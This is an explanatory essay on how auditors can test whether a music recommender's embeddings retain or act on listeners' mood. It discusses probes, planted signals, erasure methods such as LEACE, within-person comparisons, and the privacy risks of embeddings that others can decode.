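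A limit on acceptable leakage would not work if it were based on the study's own noise, because the least precise studies would get the most lenient limit. He and colleagues compare scores with a margin that they calculate by shuffling labels, which was 0.023 for the photographs and 0.0785 for the X-rays. They describe it as a detection margin, not an acceptable amount of leakage.

The upper limit applies only to the probe tested, so the auditor should repeat the test with several families of probes and require the representations to pass with all of them. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks on census and other tabular data. Five variants of logistic regression would have been a much weaker test, because they would all miss the same nonlinear patterns.

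### A planted signal

Before relying on a low score, the auditor should check that the probe can find a mood signal of the size that matters. The auditor first swaps whole sets of 15 labels between volunteers, which destroys any real link between the labels and the embeddings. The auditor then rescales the embeddings as LEACE does and shifts each embedding labelled "low" by 0.29 standard deviations in a fixed, random direction. If the embeddings roughly follow a bell curve, an ideal probe would now score 0.58. The auditor trains the usual probe on the altered data and compares its score with 0.58.

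By a rough calculation, logistic regression on all 120 numbers would score only about 0.53, even if its 990 training reports were independent. Small errors in the 120 estimated weights add up and obscure most of the signal. The probe would reach 0.58 only if the planted signal were strong enough for an ideal probe to score 0.64. The service's new score of 0.51 is therefore weak evidence against a signal of this kind.

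A simpler probe may do better. If the auditor first reduces the embedding to five numbers, the expected score is about 0.57 when the planted signal lies entirely within them and 0.50 when it lies outside them. The auditor should therefore plant signals in several places and several forms, including one that appears only in combination with the time of day. Recovering a planted signal shows that the probe can find others like it, but a real signal may take another form.

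Planting a signal in the listening logs tests more of the system. The auditor could add skips to the sessions with "low" labels and recompute their embeddings. If a probe finds the signal in the altered logs but not in the new embeddings, the recommender has discarded that signal or made it harder to extract.

### Representations with a built-in limit

A service can also make a hidden code with a billion cells impossible by changing its representation, for instance by replacing each session embedding with one of 16 codes and deleting the original. The 1,650 reports would then average about 100 per code, and the auditor could calculate the share of low reports for each code. No probe given only the code can predict mood better than those shares allow, so an upper limit based on them covers every probe. By a standard approximation, if the codes carry no information about mood, the auditor would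 need about 1,300 independent reports, or roughly 450 volunteers, for an 80% chance of showing that they carry less than 0.012 bits. However, 16 codes can hold very little information about what someone wants to hear next.

Adding random noise to the embeddings can also guarantee an upper limit on AUROC, if the distance between any two embeddings is limited before the noise is added. To guarantee an AUROC of at most 0.58 for any attribute, the noise added to each number in the embedding must have a standard deviation about 3.5 times that maximum distance, and noise that large would hide musical taste as thoroughly as mood.

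The guarantee also fails if an observer can collect several noisy versions of the same embedding and average them. A probe with an AUROC of 0.51 on one version could reach 0.60 on the average of 100 independent versions. Parikh and colleagues found this problem in a noisy representation of X-rays. Probes scored between 0.502 and 0.536 on a single version, which met the threshold, but the representation failed when the researchers tested its average or repeated versions.

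Fair normalizing flows are designed to guarantee a limit on any probe's accuracy without adding noise. They use a separate reversible network for each group, and training makes their outputs as similar as possible. Because the networks are reversible, a researcher can calculate the total variation distance δ between the output distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. No probe can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + δ)/2.

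On US census data, Parikh and colleagues calculated a bound of 0.55 for predicting sex, which corresponds to a δ of 0.10. Their strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.58. The two figures are compatible because the bound applies to balanced accuracy. The equivalent limit for AUROC is:

½ + δ − δ²/2

With a δ of 0.10, this is 0.595. The mutual information is at most δ times the entropy of the label. For mood, this limit would be 0.088 bits, about seven times the invented service's original figure.

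The calculation relies on a statistical model of the input data, so a poor model can make the bound wrong. A more basic difficulty with mood is that the service would have to know how the listener feels to choose the right network for a session, and it has decided to stop using that information.

### Failed searches as evidence

A low probe score is evidence that a mood signal is absent, even though no sample can rule out a hidden code. The evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to detect a signal if there was one. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an embedding contains a mood signal of a certain size, and the test detects such a signal 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a signal falls to 17%. If the test would have detected the signal only 10% of the time, the probability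 falls only to 49%. Planted signals help the auditor estimate the detection rate.

If varied probes repeatedly fail to find emotional information, that supports the conclusion that it is absent, though new evidence can overturn this conclusion. Each additional probe adds support to the extent that it could have found what the others missed. For example, ten probes trained on the same 110 people with the same faulty labels may all fail for the same reason.

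None of these tests could have found the billion-cell code, so they are not evidence against it. But such a code would also be hard to exploit. Yetman distinguishes between a state that carries information and a system that can exploit that information by adjusting its behaviour to what the state indicates. Without a list of the marks, the service could not act on the code, just as the auditor could not detect it.

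However, the service may be able to find other signals that the auditor cannot. If it kept the records from its old mood selector, it could train a probe on millions of labelled sessions, while the auditor has 1,650 reports. The auditor's failed search is therefore much weaker evidence about what the service could find.

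## Does retained mood information change what is recommended?

A service can hold mood information without acting on it. A probe that predicts low mood from the session embedding Z shows that someone could decode mood from Z. It does not show that the recommender's rankings depend on that information, or that any such dependence harms the listener. The recommender might ignore the pattern that the probe found. It might use the pattern to play quieter songs on a bad evening, which the listener may welcome, or to show an advertisement for a loan. The invented service's AUROC of 0.58 is consistent with all three possibilities.

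### Stored but unused

Neural networks often retain information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense pairs so that tense could not help. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in the networks' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data gave almost the same results.

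Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to 61–63%. A recommender that builds user embeddings from ready-made track vectors, as Spotify's does, can acquire mood information in the same way.

In a simpler test, a network classified pairs of letter strings by whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The insertion was noise for this task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this information, so a recommender with a large embedding may have more room for mood information that its task does not require.

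Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one, since a model cannot use information it does not have. But a low probe score does not prove that the information is missing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing certain vectors in the middle layers of object-counting image models changed the count, although probes had recovered little about the count from those vectors.

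### Removing a property to see what changes

Amnesic probing tests directly whether a model uses a property, by removing that property from the model's internal vectors and measuring how its behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Probes were 85% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%, while removing parts of speech, which probes identified with 92% accuracy, lowered it to 62%.

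BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so BERT may make slight use of that information when the word is hidden.

Any edit to a vector can lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. For parts of speech, removing random directions lowered accuracy only to 90%, which suggests that BERT uses part-of-speech information.

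This control can overturn a result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study. The original removal method trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. To remove grammatical roles such as subject and object, it made 779 deletions from vectors of only 768 numbers. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%, but random deletions lowered it to 5%, so the fall is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions. This lowered accuracy to 87%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94%, which is much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

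The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing part-of-speech information affected a language model mainly in layer 11, whereas probes detected it best in earlier layers. An auditor who erases mood only in the layer where a probe detects it best could miss the layer where the recommender uses it.

### The same experiment on a recommender

The auditor freezes the recommender, estimates the mood direction from some volunteers' reports, and erases it from other people's session embeddings. The auditor then runs the ranking step on both the original and the edited embeddings, which gives two lists for every session. The auditor can count how many of the top ten songs the lists share and compare how cheerful the two lists sound. If the service also uses the embeddings to set prices or choose advertisements, the auditor compares those as well. The auditor can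 do all of this offline, so no listener receives the altered recommendations.

The auditor then repeats the procedure with random directions. Removing some directions barely changes an embedding, so for a fair comparison the auditor chooses random directions whose removal moves the embeddings as far, on average, as removing the mood direction does. If removing the mood direction replaces three of the ten songs, and removing one of these random directions also replaces about three, the experiment provides no evidence that the ranking depends on mood.

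*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) offers a template for deciding what counts as a positive result. It tests which features of electrical brain activity a model uses, and requires four things:

- A probe can decode the feature.
- Erasing it lowers performance on test data by more than sampling error would explain.
- The result survives a correction for testing many features.
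- Erasing random directions does less damage.

In a mood audit, the change in the lists would take the place of the drop in performance.

Recommendation accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing the lists themselves. After removing gender and other attributes from user embeddings, Yu and colleagues measured how close to the top of a ten-item list the recommenders placed items that people had chosen. Their method lowered this score by 3.4% on average, but that average could reflect small changes for everyone or large changes for a few people. A large drop also doesn't show that a recommender relied on the attribute. When they added random noise to the embeddings of one film recommender, the score fell by two thirds, while a probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 71% to 66%.

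If erasing mood doesn't change the recommendations, the auditor may have erased the wrong direction. By a rough calculation, even 1,650 independent reports would give a poor estimate of the direction of a signal as weak as the invented one in 120 dimensions. Erasing the estimated direction would lower an ideal probe's AUROC only from 0.58 to about 0.57, so nearly all of the mood information would still reach the ranker. As with probes, reducing the embedding to a few numbers first may help.

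An auditor can also strengthen a signal instead of removing it. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) and *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero. Many of these numbers each correspond to one recognisable concept, and raising or lowering one steers the recommendations. An auditor could raise the number that best matches low mood and see what the recommender offers. If it offers more melancholy songs, however, the number may represent a taste for them rather than a mood.

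### Mood or current taste?

Erasure has the same difficulty, because mood and current taste are correlated. Suppose one number in the session embedding records how quiet the recent songs were, and is unrelated to the other numbers. People play slightly quieter music when they feel low, and the embedding contains no other trace of mood. The number's average differs between low and other moods, so LEACE deletes it completely, even if the difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation. Cheerful people who like quiet music lose their quiet recommendations too. The lists change a great deal, although mood accounted for almost none of the variation that LEACE removed.

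Elazar and colleagues offer a partial remedy. After removing a property, they give the model the correct labels for it and retrain the last layers. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. An auditor could instead give an offline copy of the recommender the quietness of the last few songs. If it then produces the original lists again, the loss of information about taste explains the change.

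Another option is to remove only the mood information that taste does not explain. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) describes adversarial training for protected attributes in which the adversary also receives the user's actual response to the item, so training puts less pressure on the recommender to hide differences that reflect real preferences. The paper says this "guarantees" that genuine preferences survive, but its training objective only trades accuracy against the adversary's success. Adversaries in other studies have also missed a good deal of information.

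None of these methods can separate mood from taste when the same number reflects both. A ranker that responds to quietness will, on average, recommend different songs to people when they feel low. Whether that is a problem depends on which songs it recommends and whether people asked for them.

### What reaches the ranker by other routes

Many commercial recommenders work in two stages. The first uses embeddings to pick a pool of candidates, and the second ranks them. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023) examined the first stage of a commercial podcast recommender, trained once with users' gender as an input and once without. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, a linear classifier identified gender from the user embeddings with 99% accuracy when gender was an input and about 82% when it was not. The researchers left the effect on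 the final ranked lists to future work, so the study shows that the embeddings still contained information about gender without the input, but not that this information changed anyone's recommendations.

The opposite mistake is to clear a system because a probe on Z scores 0.5. The ranker may also receive the time, the device and the last few songs directly. If C stands for these other inputs and R for the ranker's output, the data-processing inequality gives:

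I(R;M) ≤ I(Z,C;M)

The right-hand side can be well above zero even when I(Z;M) is zero. Suppose the invented service removes all mood information from Z but shows a loan advertisement only after midnight. Low moods are more common then in the invented study, so people would see the advertisement more often when they feel low. The auditor should therefore probe everything the ranker receives, or test its output.

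### Comparing a person's low and ordinary moments

The most direct test of the output skips the embedding and asks whether the same person gets different recommendations when feeling low. After each mood report, the service records what it shows the listener and what the listener has asked for, such as a search or a chosen playlist. The auditor then fits:

y_it = α_i + β · low_it + γ · r_it + e_it

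Here y_it is the outcome for person i at report t, such as a price or whether a loan advertisement appeared. α_i is that person's usual level, r_it describes the request, and e_it is the remaining variation. β is the average difference in the outcome between a person's low and ordinary moments, after accounting for the request.

With 110 volunteers and 15 reports each, such a test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. For an advertisement that normally fills one slot in ten, that is a rise from 10% to about 15% of slots. With the label errors assumed earlier, a true rise of about 8 percentage points would be measured as 5. Smaller differences could still be worth a lot of money to a large service, but detecting them would require more volunteers.

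The auditor needs to define carefully what counts as a request. The recommender computes its lists from its inputs, so accounting for all of them would leave no difference except deliberate randomness. A search for "sad songs" is clearly a request, while the hour and the device are not. Recent plays could be either, so the auditor should report β with and without accounting for them. The auditor should also use recommendations made after the mood report, since earlier ones may have caused the mood.

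The auditor can also replay a session with one input altered. For example, changing only the time from 1 p.m. to 1 a.m. shows how a proxy for mood affects the lists, prices or advertisements. This method needs no mood reports, but it tests only the proxies that the auditor thinks of.

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta study that similarly compared teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies with other teenagers. According to a summary of the story by the news site cnyes, the study surveyed 1,149 teenagers and sampled the posts they saw over three months. Posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers in the first group saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

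That difference in exposure is large, but Meta's researchers noted that it was only a correlation and that some teenagers may have sought out such posts. The posts may also have caused the bad feelings. Comparing each teenager's better and worse days, while adjusting for searches and followed accounts, would rule out stable differences between teenagers as the explanation.

Outside researchers may be able to run such a test without a platform's help. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* followed 358 people aged 13 to 18 for two weeks, combining experience sampling with copies of their platform data. Of these, 78.9% donated Instagram data and 65.8% TikTok data. The method would work for recommendations only if the donated files list what the platform showed and when, not just what people clicked.

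A difference in treatment does not by itself prove harm. To measure harm, the service could randomly assign some users to recommendations made without the mood information, then compare their spending, later regret or mood with those of users who get the original recommendations. If people who feel low spend less and regret less with the altered recommendations, the original ones were probably harming them.

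### Is decodability a risk in itself?

Some researchers regard decodable information as a risk even if the current model never uses it. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men from women in photographs. A second model identified people's race from the network's internal vectors with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for guessing. The accuracy was almost as high when the first network had trained on faces of only one race.

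They argue that a company can adapt such a network to a purpose nobody had in mind when it collected the data, even after deleting that data. Removing the information from the vectors gave limited protection. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of predicting race to 53%, but a learned transformation of the vectors raised it to 59%.

Others have many chances to use the mood information left in recommender embeddings. Beková and Alves note that companies often share user and item embeddings with outside providers, and that people tend to assume the numbers are private because nobody can read them. In their tests with 1,000 films, someone who knew only the titles could usually match an embedding of a film's plot description to the right title. Companies also reuse embeddings as inputs to other models, so a new pricing model could learn to use mood information that the song ranker had ignored.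 Even Ravichander and colleagues, who reject probes as evidence of what a model uses, consider them informative about what information a representation makes available to later models.

Parikh and colleagues argue that decodability alone does not explain unequal treatment. A representation that contains only what a task requires can still reveal which group someone belongs to, if the groups differ in ways that matter for the task. Removing this information can make treatment less equal. When they removed sex from Dutch census records, the AUROC for predicting job level fell from 0.90 to 0.71, and the gap in error rates between men and women rose from 0.05 to 0.31. When they removed only the information about sex that remained among people with the same job level, the AUROC was 0.89 and the gap was 0.03.

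The same could happen with mood. If people want different music when they feel low, a recommender that treats every mood alike will serve them worse at those times. Parikh and colleagues accept, however, that models can use group membership as a shortcut, and they recommend keeping only as much group information as is needed for accurate and fair predictions.

Their objection concerns how a model treats people now, while Song and Shmatikov worry about what someone could do with the stored vectors later. That later risk matters more when a service keeps user embeddings for years or shares them with other companies. If a service deletes its session embeddings within the hour and uses them only to choose songs, a probe score matters much less than the recommendations the listener sees.
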